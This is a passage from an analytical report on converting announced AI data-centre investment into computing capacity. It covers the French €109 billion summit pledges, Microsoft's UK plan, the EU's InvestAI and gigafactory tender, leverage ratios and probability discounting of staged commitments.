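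Complete AI data centres account for €64.4 billion, or 59% of the total. The figure could be as low as €44.4 billion, because Evertiq, an electronics news site, puts the Emirati pledge at €30–50 billion, or as high as €72.4 billion if all of the mixed money turns out to be for AI data centres. The compute share is therefore between 40% and 66%, and most of the uncertainty comes from one project, the MGX campus.

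Reading the official wording helps separate compute from other spending. Evertiq describes Iliad's €3 billion as spending on AI infrastructure, but according to Business France's official description, it also pays for Kyutai, a research laboratory, and for a deal that gives Iliad's mobile customers a premium chatbot.

The price per megawatt is a useful check on the labels. Treating a euro as a dollar again, a complete AI data centre should cost about €38 million per megawatt of IT power, and an empty building about €12 million. Evroc's project works out at €42 million, so it must include the chips. Data4 wanted to treble its planned capacity from over 500 MW, adding about 1,000 MW for €15 billion, or €15 million per megawatt. Prologis's project comes to €9 million. Both figures are close to the price of an empty building, and both companies are in the property business. Developers often quote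 facility power instead of IT power, which makes a megawatt look up to 29% cheaper at a peak PUE of 1.4, but this isn't enough to make a complete data centre look like an empty building. Fluidstack fails the check, because €10 billion for a gigawatt is about the price of an empty building and a fifth of what MGX might spend on the same power. It still belongs with the complete data centres because the company promised a supercomputer and called the sum an initial investment.

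The three projects in the "AI buildings" class total €18.9 billion, which would pay for enough space to house about 1.6 GW of computing. Filling that space would take another €41 billion of servers, and the list includes no buyer for them. Dividing the €18.9 billion by the full cost per gigawatt would give 0.5 GW of computing that no one has promised to buy.

#### Money announced before

Some of the French total was not new. Digital Realty's plan starts in 2020 and contains at most €1 billion of further investment. Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government file dated four days before the summit, lists Amazon's €1.2 billion and Equinix's €630 million among the announcements of May 2024. It dates a further €750 million from Equinix to 2022. Stargardter's *FACTBOX-Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges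 at France's AI summit* (2025), the Reuters summary of the pledges, treats the €630 million as part of the €750 million. Counting it that way would lower the total to €109.1 billion, which still fits the headline.

All three plans are for general cloud or colocation, so the sorting has already removed them from the compute share. Repeated announcements distort the estimate more when the money is for AI. In 2026 Brookfield announced €30 billion for AI infrastructure in France, and ActuIA notes that this includes the €20 billion from the summit. Adding the two announcements gives €50 billion, which is €20 billion too much.

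A single list can count the same project twice if it includes both the host and the tenant, as could happen with Oracle and OpenAI at Abilene. Eclairion, which has a site for AI supercomputers south of Paris, and Mistral, which planned its first cluster in the same area, have separate entries. According to BeBeez, Mistral was working with Eclairion to bring its first 18,000 GPUs online. Neither entry has an amount, so any overlap doesn't affect the €109 billion.

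#### The state's own spending

Sorting France's public AI strategy the same way gives a very different result. The strategy's second phase, from 2022, had €1 billion. Business France lists €400 million of direct aid for research and development and a €360 million programme for nine research and training centres. If both came out of the €1 billion and do not overlap, at most €240 million was left for everything else, including the extension of Jean Zay, the country's most powerful supercomputer. The compute share of one French announcement therefore can't be used to estimate the share of another.

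### How much of the €109 billion suited frontier training

*France and the EU announced big AI investments*, an essay published at the time, used the official list to estimate how much of the money would pay for infrastructure relevant to training frontier models. It arrived at about €65 billion for France and about €20 billion of the European Commission's €200 billion InvestAI total. The French figure includes €50 billion for the MGX campus, €10 billion for Fluidstack and €5 billion for Apollo's energy projects. A more conservative estimate counts only €30 billion for the campus and excludes Apollo, which leaves €40 billion.

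The essay separately lists about €25 billion for projects that would each add more than 100 MW of capacity but probably spread it around the country. These are planned by Brookfield's Data4, Digital Realty, Evroc, Prologis and Sesterce. The list also includes Iliad and Eclairion, though the essay could not find a clear amount for either. The stated sums total €27.9 billion, but the essay gives a rounder figure because it was sometimes unclear how much of the money was new.

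| What counts as relevant | € billion | Share of €109 billion |
|---|---|---|
| MGX campus at its lower price, and Fluidstack | 40 | 37% |
| MGX campus at its upper price, and Fluidstack | 60 | 55% |
| The same, with Apollo's energy money | 65 | 60% |
| The same, with the dispersed sites | about 90 | 83% |

The essay's €65 billion is close to the €64.4 billion for complete AI data centres in the sorting above, but this is a coincidence. The sorting leaves out Apollo's €5 billion and includes €4.4 billion from Evroc and Sesterce.

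Apollo's €5 billion has the weakest case for inclusion in the €65 billion. The essay includes it because data centres for frontier training are especially likely to need new power supplies, but acknowledges a lack of confirmation that the money was for this. Business France's entry does not settle the matter, since it describes Apollo as "prepared to finance" energy projects and mentions both French AI and the energy needs of economic growth in general. Even if all the money went to power plants for AI, dividing €5 billion by $38 billion per gigawatt would add about 158,000 H100e that the money does not buy. The €60 billion in the second row is a better upper figure.

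Some of the money for the dispersed sites does buy chips. The essay set these sites aside because training across several locations is less efficient and the official descriptions mention no high-capacity links between them. That was reasonable for the essay's question, but in a full estimate the frontier ratio already treats each site separately. Removing the dispersed sites from the compute share as well counts their separation against them twice, and leaves out capacity that could still run chatbots or train smaller models. Evroc's €4 billion should therefore stay in the compute share and get its own frontier ratio, which is about 0.08 when its 96 MW is compared with Colossus 2.

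### Microsoft's $30 billion for the UK

In September 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest $30 billion in the UK from 2025 to 2028. Unlike most sponsors, it published a breakdown. Half is capital spending on cloud and AI infrastructure, and the other half supports continuing operations, including a workforce of 6,000 whose work ranges from AI research to sales and making computer games. *Building the foundations of the UK’s intelligence economy* (Hardman, 2026), by the head of Microsoft in the UK and Ireland, gives the same split and adds that the operating half includes skills training.

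At most half of the $30 billion can count towards compute, and the true share is probably well below that, because the $15 billion of capital spending covers general cloud as well as AI. The only AI cluster that Microsoft described was a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia GPUs at Loughton in Essex, to be built with the British company Nscale. Data Centre Review's *Microsoft ups the stakes with $30 billion investment in the UK* puts its capacity at 50 MW. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $1.9 billion, or 13% of the capital spending and 6% of the $30 billion. It would provide about 60,000 H100e, or 4% of Colossus 2's compute. The compute share of the $30 billion was therefore between 6% and 50%.

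The money is also not all for new capacity. Briefly's *Microsoft trumps Google with $30 billion investment in the UK* reports that Microsoft said the investment includes its existing data centres and an expansion of them.

Google's UK announcement that week was harder to split between infrastructure and other spending. The Next Platform's *Nvidia And Hyperscaler Friends Do Massive AI Deals In The UK* puts it at $6.8 billion for infrastructure and AI research, including the work of Google DeepMind in London. The only item with a price is a $1 billion data centre, so only about 15% of the total is identifiable as infrastructure. The remaining $5.8 billion could include more infrastructure, such as servers, or other expenses, such as salaries.

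### Power plants, unknown tenants and leases

Some spending falls between the classes, such as a power plant that supplies a data centre and also sells electricity to the grid. The fairest way to divide the plant's cost is by contracted output. If a 500 MW plant costs €1 billion and the data centre has a contract for 300 MW, then €600 million is dedicated power and €400 million belongs with everything else. Neither sum should be included when converting spending to compute at $38 billion per gigawatt, because that figure excludes generation. An analyst who wants to include the plant has to add the cost of generation to the cost per gigawatt. Epoch AI expects on-site generation to raise the cost of a facility, so a sponsor who has to build a power plant will get fewer chips for the same total.

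A contract to buy electricity is an operating cost, even if it leads someone else to build a wind farm. Equinix's entry on the French list mentions seven 20-year contracts of this kind, for over 100 MW of new generating capacity. They may make its data centres more secure, but they don't add computing capacity.

For a data centre with no known tenant, an analyst should first check whether the money includes chips. If it does, the computing will exist whoever rents it, although the analyst still needs to know how much one developer can use. If it does not, the building counts as an AI building only when the sponsor has published a design for AI racks or a number of GPUs. Telehouse meets this test, but Data4 and Prologis are classed as AI buildings only because their owners said the money was for AI. A stricter analyst would move their €18.5 billion to general colocation. This would not change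 the compute share, because no one has yet paid for servers in either case.

A known tenant can also leave. DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* calls Microsoft the site's would-be anchor tenant. Microsoft withdrew in October 2026, leaving Loughton without its only publicly announced customer, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Williams (2026), in *Data center, Microsoft abandons the Nscale project*, cites media reports that the grid operator cannot connect the site before the next decade. Nscale still wants to go ahead with other energy sources. Until it names a customer or buys the chips itself, Loughton should count as a building with no servers. The lower limit for Microsoft's compute share then falls from 6% to zero, because no other part of the $30 billion has a stated number of AI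 chips. Microsoft was nearing completion of data centres in west London and Newport in June, but Hardman gives no chip count for either.

Leases need different arithmetic. A company may announce the whole rent on a multi-year lease as an investment, and that rent covers electricity, staff and the owner's cost of capital as well as the hardware. Epoch AI's model puts the full annual cost of an AI data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion per gigawatt, so for a lease that includes the chips:

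```
leased capacity (GW)  =  total rent in $ billion / (years × 8.5)
```

A $17 billion lease over ten years pays for 0.2 GW, and the same total over five years pays for 0.4 GW. Dividing $17 billion by the usual $38 billion per gigawatt would give 0.45 GW in both cases, more than double the correct figure for the ten-year lease. The result also depends heavily on how long the servers last. Epoch AI's annual cost figure rises to about $13 billion per gigawatt if they last three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven, so the ten-year lease pays for between 0.13 and 0.24 GW. Any profit the owner makes beyond the cost of capital lowers the capacity further. If the headline total already includes the owner's construction spending, the rent should not be counted.

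### The objection that money is fungible

A sceptic could say that sorting by label is pointless because money is fungible. If Apollo pays for a developer's power plant, the developer can buy chips with the money it saves. A ministry that receives a grant for training courses can move its own budget for those courses to a supercomputer. The labels would then show how sponsors want to present the money, but very little about what it will add.

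This is true within a single budget, but most large announcements combine many budgets. The French list has 14 entries from separate investors, and Prologis cannot spend MGX's money on servers. Moving money around also doesn't change what a gigawatt costs. Someone still has to pay about $26 billion for the servers, and an announcement that names no buyer for them leaves that money unaccounted for, however the rest is spent.

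The labels are also only a first guess, and analysts can use prices and chip counts to correct them. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a Washington think tank's index of 185 government-backed projects, classifies Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud as infrastructure, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. If these are GB200s, a complete data centre for 4,000 of them would cost about $320 million, or 9% of the budget. Either the project will have far more chips than the index lists, or most of the money is for something else. If the listed chip count is about right, an analyst who treated the whole budget as compute spending would overestimate the computing about elevenfold.

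The objection is strongest when one company makes the whole promise. Microsoft decides how to divide its British capital spending between AI chips and ordinary cloud servers, and it can move chips between countries. It could send the GPUs planned for Loughton to a data centre abroad, fill its British sites with ordinary servers and still spend the full $15 billion in the UK.

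## Public money, private money and money still to be raised

After estimating the compute share, an analyst needs to find out who will pay it and when. A developer has to buy the chips before a data centre opens, and the site earns nothing until the chips are running. Much of the public support for AI data centres arrives after that purchase, and some never becomes a payment. Adding such support to private investment therefore overstates the money available for construction.

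### The forms of public money

| Form | How it works | Does it pay for chips before the facility opens? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The state gives money and doesn't ask for it back | Yes, if the rules allow hardware and the state pays in advance instead of refunding costs |
| Equity | The state buys part of the company that owns the facility | Yes |
| Loan | The state lends money and expects repayment with interest | Yes |
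| Guarantee | The state promises to cover a lender's losses if the borrower fails | No, the lender's money does |
| Tax relief | The state collects less tax from the owner | Mostly no, though relief from sales tax makes the chips cheaper |
| Purchase commitment | The state promises to buy computing time once the facility runs | No |
| Redirected budget | The state moves money from one programme to another | It depends which of the other forms the money then takes |

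Only three of these forms put cash into construction, so for public and private payers alike:

```
construction money  =  grants paid in advance + equity + loans
```

Suppose a data centre costs €1 billion. Shareholders put in €400 million and a bank lends €600 million. The state guarantees half of the loan and promises to buy €200 million of computing time. The builders will have €1 billion to spend, although a minister could add everything up and announce €1.5 billion. The guarantee and the purchase commitment make it more likely that the bank and the shareholders will pay, so they raise the firmness factor for the private money.

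A redirected budget is money moved from another planned use. If a ministry takes €500 million from a planned university supercomputer and gives it to a new AI cluster, the cluster has the full €500 million, but the country's total computing capacity may not rise at all. An analyst should count the money when calculating the cluster's frontier ratio and leave it out when adding up new national capacity.

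Public bodies can also help without spending anything. The Catalan government has approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of industrial land for a planned AI site at Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). The land may be essential to the project, but its sale provides no money for chips.

### Mobilised money and the leverage ratio

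Mobilised money is investment that a public body expects others to make because of its own contribution. The leverage ratio is usually the project's total investment divided by the public contribution, so if a public fund puts €100 million into a €500 million data centre, the ratio is 5. Some sponsors divide only the private money by the public money, which gives 4, so it helps to check which version an announcement uses.

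Neither version shows what the public money caused. Suppose that private investors would have spent €300 million on a smaller data centre without the fund. The fund then added €200 million of investment, its own €100 million included. Economists call this additionality, and it can go into the ratio:

```
leverage ratio       =  total investment / public contribution
                     =  500 / 100  =  5

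additional leverage  =  (total investment − investment that would have happened anyway)
                        / public contribution
                     =  (500 − 300) / 100  =  2
```

Governments often use the ratio in the other direction, to get a large headline figure from a small budget. In 2015 the EU set up the European Fund for Strategic Investments with €21 billion of guarantees and capital from the EU budget and the European Investment Bank. The EU assumed a ratio of 15 and announced €315 billion.

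The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, examined this fund in a 2019 special report. It found that the fund had raised finance for substantial extra investment, but that the figures for mobilised investment were too high in some cases. Some of the fund's money had replaced other lending by the EU and the bank, and some went to projects that could have found finance elsewhere, though on different terms. In a 2024 report on the EU's AI policy, the auditors found that the Commission had spent more on AI research without drawing in significantly more private co-financing.

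Both reports give good reason to treat a mobilised sum as a target until investors sign agreements. However, neither report dealt with giant data centres or supplies a percentage by which an analyst could discount the next announced sum.

### InvestAI's €200 billion

On 11 February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a programme called InvestAI at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its headline figure was €200 billion:

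| Part of InvestAI | € billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public money, from existing EU programmes | 50 | 25% |
| Money expected from companies and investors | 150 | 75% |
| **Total** | **200** | **100%** |
| Of which for AI gigafactories | 20 | 10% |

The €200 billion total is four times the Commission's €50 billion, which implies a leverage ratio of 4. The Commission said its share would come from existing programmes, so the €50 billion was mostly money already in the EU's budget. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, had already pledged the other €150 billion at the summit, so adding the two announcements together gives €350 billion but counts that €150 billion twice.

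Only the €20 billion for gigafactories (large, publicly backed AI data centres) was clearly for compute. The other €180 billion could include more compute, but the announcement gave no figure. If the gigafactory money had the same public share as the whole programme, €5 billion of it would be public.

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Its slides for possible bidders, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), list a budget of €4.1 billion from three EU programmes, about 8% of the €50 billion. That budget has to cover supercomputers, smaller AI centres, quantum machines and research as well as gigafactories.

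### The gigafactory tender of July 2026

EuroHPC JU opened the tender for gigafactories on 30 July 2026. News reports that day gave three different amounts, which are all correct but cover different parts of the money. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the EU was offering €10 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) described a €30 billion tender with about €1 billion committed.

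The tender is for up to seven projects, four medium and three large. The slides give the EU's planned contribution to each project, in two phases:

```
EU, Phase 1       =  4 × €0.1 billion + 3 × €0.2 billion  =  €1 billion
EU, Phase 2       =  4 × €0.4 billion + 3 × €0.8 billion  =  €4 billion
Member states     =  the same again                       =  €5 billion
All public money                                          =  €10 billion
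```

The slides were preliminary, but their totals match those given for the final tender in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) by Open Future, a digital policy think tank. The rest of the headline figure is private money. EuroHPC JU expects the public money to help unlock more than €20 billion of private investment (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

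| Source | € billion | How firm it was in early December 2026 | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Phase 1 | 1 | In the current EU budget | After the site opens |
| Member states, Phase 1 | 1 | Pledged, and probably binding | After the site opens |
| EU, Phase 2 | 4 | Depends on an EU budget not yet adopted | After the site expands |
| Member states, Phase 2 | 4 | Depends on the EU's part | After the site expands |
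| Private investors | Over 20 | Expected | Before the site opens |
| **Total** | **Over 30** | | |

The firm EU money is therefore about 3% of the headline figure, or 7% with the member states' matching sum. The slides describe national pledges as indicative at the launch and binding six weeks before the tender closes. If the final rules kept this, the pledges became binding by 22 October at the latest. Portugal, for example, offered up to €200 million for its bid at Sines, and EuroHPC JU would match that sum, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The slides give the same amount for Phase 1 of a large project.

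#### Why the public share does not build anything

The regulation behind the tender let the EU and member states either pay directly towards the computing hardware or promise to buy computing time. Open Future reports that the tender uses the second method, so the private partners have to finance the whole facility before it opens. Under the terms in the slides, the operator can claim payment at the end of each quarter for the computing it delivered in that quarter. The €1 billion is committed, since it is in an adopted budget, but none of it is available to buy chips before the site is running.

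The rules cap the EU's purchases at 17% of the cost of a facility's computing infrastructure. Member states have to contribute at least as much, and the slides put the limit for all public money at a third of the cost. If €5 billion of EU money is 17% of the cost, the computing infrastructure costs €29.4 billion. The "mobilised" €20 billion is roughly what remains after the public purchases, so it looks more like a result of the funding rule than a forecast based on what investors have offered.

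It also understates how much the investors have to raise at the start. They can't use the €10 billion of public payments to buy the hardware, because those payments come later. To qualify for the full €10 billion, they need to raise enough for about €29 billion of computing infrastructure. If "computing infrastructure" covers only servers and networks, which make up $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt, the complete sites would cost about €43 billion.

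The calculation also works in reverse. If investors raise only €20 billion, about €13.7 billion pays for servers and networks, and the cap then limits public purchases to €4.7 billion. The construction money for estimating computing capacity is then €20 billion, which the later public payments help to repay.

#### How much of the running cost the public would cover

A purchase commitment is worth most to a lender when it covers a large part of the site's costs. For one gigawatt, the public would pay 34% of the $26 billion for servers and networks, or $8.8 billion. The contract terms in the slides allow five to seven years of service after an 18-month set-up. Spread over five years, the payment would be $1.8 billion a year, or 21% of the $8.5 billion full annual cost of a gigawatt in Epoch AI's model. Over seven years, the share would be 15%.

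Tim Höttges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, arrived at a similar but lower figure. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Höttges had expected public customers to use 30–35% of a gigafactory. Because the 30–35% applies only to the computing part, he put the real figure at 10–15% at most. He also said that operators must keep 60% of their capacity available for the public sector, which would leave expensive chips idle, and that Telekom's investors could not finance a project on these terms for now.

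The calculation from the slides supports the main point of the complaint, that public purchases would cover a fifth of the costs or less and other customers would have to pay the rest. However, a likely bidder has a motive to complain while the terms could still change.

### From 76 expressions of interest to the December deadline

In 2025, the Commission asked who might want to build a gigafactory and received 76 expressions of interest worth €230 billion, more than eleven times the €20 billion set aside under InvestAI. The expressions of interest were not binding and took little effort to submit, but officials presented them as a sign of strong demand. The proposals averaged about €3 billion each, below the €4–5 billion the Commission later gave as the minimum investment for one gigafactory.

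The tender required each bidder to name its partners, show how it would finance the site and fix a price for computing time. The original deadline was 12 November 2026. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the Spanish bid as far from ready to meet the EU's timetable.

In October, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed the extension to a lack of offers. That lack is weak evidence of low interest, because the article appeared three weeks before the original deadline and bidders for large contracts rarely submit that early. The extension suggests that some consortia needed more time.

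On 16 November, five companies, including Nokia and the telecoms company Telia, formed a consortium to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Another member, Nscale, had lost Microsoft as the tenant for its British site at Loughton a month earlier. Telekom still had not made an investment decision in mid-November. The German builder Hochtief then lost two partners, the telecoms company Vodafone and the web host Ionos, according to a *Handelsblatt* report cited in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026). On the day of the deadline, a German news item still described Hochtief's application as planned (*Bericht*, 2026).

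By 5 December, EuroHPC JU had apparently not said how many bids it had received. The number matters because the €10 billion and €20 billion figures both assume seven projects. According to the slides, public bodies can buy at most €1 billion of computing time from a medium project and €2 billion from a large one. If only two medium and two large projects go ahead, the public total falls to €6 billion, and the private total presumably falls too.

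#### Public money on the private side

Some of the "private" €20 billion may also come from governments. The Spanish bid includes the Catalan government and SETT, a state company that invests in technology. According to Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026), three private companies were to hold 47% of the company that would build and run the site. The other 53% may not all be public, because the bid also includes the software company Multiverse Computing. A state development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, steers the Portuguese bid.

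State equity helps the construction budget more than a purchase commitment does, because it can pay for chips before the site opens. But it can make the leverage ratio, private money divided by public money, misleading. Suppose a site costs €5 billion and public bodies promise to buy €1.5 billion of computing time. If the €5 billion includes €1 billion of state equity, private investors put in €4 billion and the public side has committed €2.5 billion in equity and purchases. Counting the whole €5 billion as private money gives a ratio of 3.3, but the correct ratio is 1.6.

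### Counting one project several times

A large data centre involves a government, a cloud company and a chip maker, and each has a reason to announce it. Suppose a hypothetical site costs €10 billion, including €5 billion for chips. The cloud company announces a €10 billion investment. The chip maker announces a €5 billion partnership, meaning the chips it will sell to the cloud company. The government announces a €12 billion programme, which combines the cloud company's €10 billion with its own promise to buy €2 billion of computing time. The three announcements total €27 billion, although the site costs €10 billion.

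The money is harder to follow when the chip maker also invests in its customer. If the chip maker buys €1 billion of new shares in the cloud company, and the cloud company spends that cash on chips, the €1 billion goes back to the chip maker. The money still pays for real hardware, but it is already part of the €10 billion, so adding the share purchase as an extra investment would count it twice.

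The gigafactory tender could produce the same problem. Portugal can announce its €200 million, which EuroHPC JU includes in its €10 billion. A winning consortium at Sines would announce the cost of the whole site, then later recover part of it from the public payments. Totals announced at different times can also overlap. The €30 billion tender of 2026 carries out the gigafactory plan for which InvestAI reserved €20 billion in 2025, so the two figures should not be added to get €50 billion.

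The best way to avoid double counting is to keep one record per site. The analyst records the construction cost once, then lists the shareholders, lenders and grants that fund it. Payments between the parties, such as rent, chip sales and purchases of computing time, go in a separate column and stay out of the total. If two announcements can't be matched to sites, it is safer to give a range from the larger announcement alone to the sum of both.

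Comparing company names can reveal overlaps that comparing site names would miss. Hochtief, for example, is mostly owned by ACS, the Spanish builder that is also in the Spanish bid. The two bids are for different sites, so counting both isn't double counting. But one group may have to find money for both, so their chances of success are not independent.

### Public and private ownership as a starting point

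When an announcement doesn't say who will pay, past ownership is a reasonable first guide. Pilz and colleagues collected data on AI supercomputers that cover perhaps 10–20% of the world's capacity. Companies owned about 80% of the computing performance in that data in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. The most powerful public system, El Capitan at a US government laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus 1, then the largest private one. Companies own the chips in all five of the largest AI data centres in late 2026.

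For an ordinary AI cluster, an analyst could therefore start by assuming that private companies will pay 80% of the cost. For a frontier-scale cluster, the assumed private share should start close to 100% and be lowered only if the announcement includes a public budget of many billions. Ownership is only a rough guide to who pays, since a company can own a cluster that a government helped to finance with loans or tax relief.

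This starting point also shows which facts are worth looking for. Suppose that private companies are due to pay 80% and are 40% likely to deliver, while the state is 90% likely to deliver the rest:

```
firmness  =  0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9  =  0.50
```

Firmness rises to 0.52 if the analyst confirms that the public money is certain, and to 0.66 if the chance of getting the private money turns out to be 60%. A signed loan for the private part would therefore change the estimate far more than another budget document. Analysts may still spend most of their time on public budgets, because these are easier to look up than private financing plans.

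### Whether public money draws in private capital

A small public contribution can plausibly bring in much more private money, because lenders to data centres care about whether customers will pay for long enough to cover the loan. Open Future cites a Commission study that found operators often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because contracts with these companies let them recover their investment faster. A government that signs as the first customer could give lenders the same assurance about a site without such a tenant.

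The size of the effect depends on the contract. Suppose a data centre costs €1 billion, of which €684 million is for servers and networks. If public bodies bought computing time worth 34% of that €684 million, the most the cap allows, they would spend €233 million, or about €47 million a year for five years. A cautious bank might want this income to be 1.3 times the yearly loan payments, which would limit the payments to about €36 million. At 6% interest over five years, that would cover a loan of about €150 million, even if other customers paid for all the electricity and staff.

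The public contract therefore secures about 15% of the construction cost. A full leverage ratio of 3 or 4 depends on shareholders and banks believing other customers will follow. The contract may help persuade them, because EuroHPC JU has an outside financial firm check each business plan before it chooses the winners. But the contract doesn't remove the risk that much of the site will stand empty.

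Telekom's experience in Munich suggests that the main constraint is a lack of customers. According to Bernhard, its AI data centre there sold out within months of opening in February 2026, and the company is now spending almost €250 million to expand it. Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member responsible for the site, said that money, land and even electricity were available, but everyone offering them asked whether Telekom could fill the capacity. If this is true elsewhere, a purchase commitment is the right kind of help, though the EU may not be buying enough.

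Munich is also evidence for the opposite view, that the private capital would have come anyway. Telekom built the site before the gigafactory tender opened and is expanding it without a gigafactory contract. The tender may well favour projects like this, because bidders have to show demand, for example through letters of intent and signed customer contracts, and EuroHPC JU scores them on their investment and the strength of their business plan. These are sensible tests for avoiding failures, but they also favour the consortia that could most easily build without public support.

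Private money that would have come without public support still buys chips, and it is more likely to arrive, which makes an estimate of computing capacity more certain. But adding the gigafactory to a forecast that already includes the same company's expansion plans would count the same chips twice. If investors will pay only because of the public contract, the project adds more capacity but is less certain, because a delay in the EU budget or a change in the terms could stop it. A sponsor who says the private money is both secure and entirely dependent on public support should be able to show a signed agreement that links the two.

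EuroHPC JU plans to choose the winners of the tender in early 2027 and keep a reserve list. The losing consortia's decisions will then offer a rough test of how much the public contract mattered. If most of them build their sites anyway, the contract probably made little difference to the winners. If they give up, it mattered more, although they may also have lost because their projects were weaker.

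## Discounting conditional and staged commitments

The firmness factor needs a probability that each payer's money will arrive. If the investment has several phases, the analyst has to estimate this probability separately for each phase, based on how far it has progressed, because the first phase may have a loan and a building permit while the last has only been announced in a press release.

### From a public statement to a payment

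A large data-centre project usually passes through six steps:

| Step | What has happened | What it binds the parties to |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A sponsor has named a sum or a site | Nothing |
| Letter of intent | The parties have signed an outline of a deal | Usually only side terms, such as confidentiality |
| Conditional contract | The parties have signed a full contract that depends on, for example, a permit | Carrying out the deal, once every condition holds |
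| Financial close | Lenders and shareholders have signed, and the project can draw the money | Providing the money, while the project keeps to the loan terms |
| Chip orders | The owner has ordered servers with delivery dates | Buying them, or paying the charge for cancelling |
| Payment | The supplier has delivered and the owner has paid | Nothing further, as the chips exist |

A veda.ng blog essay on AI project financing reduces these steps to three amounts: announced, funded and spent. If a sentence in a press release mentions money but no closing date or movement of cash, the essay treats that money as still only announced.

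The order of these steps can vary. A company with enough cash needs no lender, and some owners order chips before their loans close. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), construction at Abilene began in the second quarter of 2024, more than six months before OpenAI and its partners announced the programme that now includes the site. Each step is therefore worth checking separately, even if a later one has already happened.

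Conditional contracts are the hardest to value, since the condition may be a routine permit or something nobody in the project controls. The second phase of the EU's gigafactory tender, for example, depends on a budget that the EU has not adopted.

### What common wording commits anyone to

Sponsors often choose words that sound firm but leave them free to do much less:

| Wording | Example | What it commits the sponsor to |
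|---|---|---|
| "Intends to invest" | $500 billion for Stargate, OpenAI's US data-centre programme | Nothing |
| "Up to" | SoftBank's plan for up to €75 billion and 5 GW in France | Nothing, as it sets a maximum and no minimum |
| "Initial" or "first phase" | €45 billion of that plan, for 3.1 GW by 2031 | At most the first phase |
| "Over the coming years" | Any total without yearly amounts | No amount in any particular year |
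| "Can scale to" | 1.5 GW at two Stargate sites | Nothing, as it describes what a site could hold |
| "Option" | Nvidia's option on 3.75 GW at a site in Ohio | The seller must hold the capacity, but the buyer need not take it |

Nandlall gives both sets of figures for SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. An analyst should enter the French plan as two phases, €45 billion and then up to €30 billion, and assign each phase its own probability.

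The wording can also change as people repeat it. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a company that "intends to invest" $500 billion. On the same day, President Trump said the company would invest "$500 billion at least", according to a transcript excerpt published by Just Security. Later accounts, including Nandlall's, describe a pledge of up to $500 billion. The sponsor's own document is the best place to check whether a sum is a plan, a minimum or a maximum.

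### Multiplying along the chain

The method gives each phase a probability on the assumption that the phase before it went ahead. The chance of reaching a given phase is the product of all the probabilities up to that point:

```
chance of phase k   =  p1 × p2 × … × pk

expected capacity   =  sum over all phases of
                       (capacity of phase k × chance of phase k)
```

Suppose a sponsor announces a one-gigawatt site in three phases:

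| Phase | Capacity | Chance if the previous phase opens | Overall chance | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 MW | 0.8 | 0.80 | 160 MW |
| 2 | 300 MW | 0.5 | 0.40 | 120 MW |
| 3 | 500 MW | 0.4 | 0.16 | 80 MW |
| **Total** | **1,000 MW** | | | **360 MW** |

The expected capacity is 36% of the headline figure, and the full gigawatt has a 16% chance. A common mistake is to multiply each phase by its own conditional probability and ignore the probabilities of the earlier phases. That would give 160 + 150 + 200 = 510 MW, which is 42% too high.

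Each probability may depend on several conditions. A phase that needs a permit, a power connection, a loan and a tenant has a 66% chance if each is 90% likely once the ones before it are in place. People tend to judge the conditions one at a time, find each likely, and end up too confident about the whole phase.

The probabilities in the table are guesses, so it helps to vary them. Raising all three by 0.1 gives an expected capacity of 477 MW and a 27% chance of the full gigawatt. Lowering them by 0.1 gives 266 MW and an 8% chance. The estimated chance of completing the site is therefore much less certain than the expected capacity.

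Each probability also needs a date, because a delay lowers the frontier ratio. For example, the estimate should be the chance that a project opens by June 2028, rather than the chance that it ever opens.

#### Expected capacity and the chance of passing a threshold

The site in the example has a 20% chance of providing nothing, a 40% chance of stopping at 200 MW, a 24% chance of stopping at 500 MW and a 16% chance of reaching 1,000 MW. The average, 360 MW, is not one of the possible outcomes, but it is useful for adding up many projects, for example to forecast a country's total computing capacity or electricity demand.

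The site's expected capacity is a poor guide to whether it will be frontier-scale. The minimum suggested earlier for a cluster that opens now is a third of Colossus 2's capacity, or about 490,000 H100e, which needs about 410 MW. The expected 360 MW is below that, but the site would have a 40% chance of reaching 410 MW if all its phases could open today. A fully funded site of exactly 360 MW would have the same expected capacity but no chance of reaching the minimum.

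The threshold for frontier-scale compute will also be higher when later phases open. If the third phase opened in January 2028 with chips as efficient as today's, the full gigawatt would have about a third of the capacity that Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion. By then a leading training run may need half of the largest site or more, so the project might fall short even if every phase is built.

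### Phases and projects that fail together

The chain already accounts for the fact that a later phase can't go ahead without the earlier ones, but news about one phase should also change the estimates for the rest. A lender who watched the first phase open on time will be more willing to finance the second, and a long delay will have the opposite effect.

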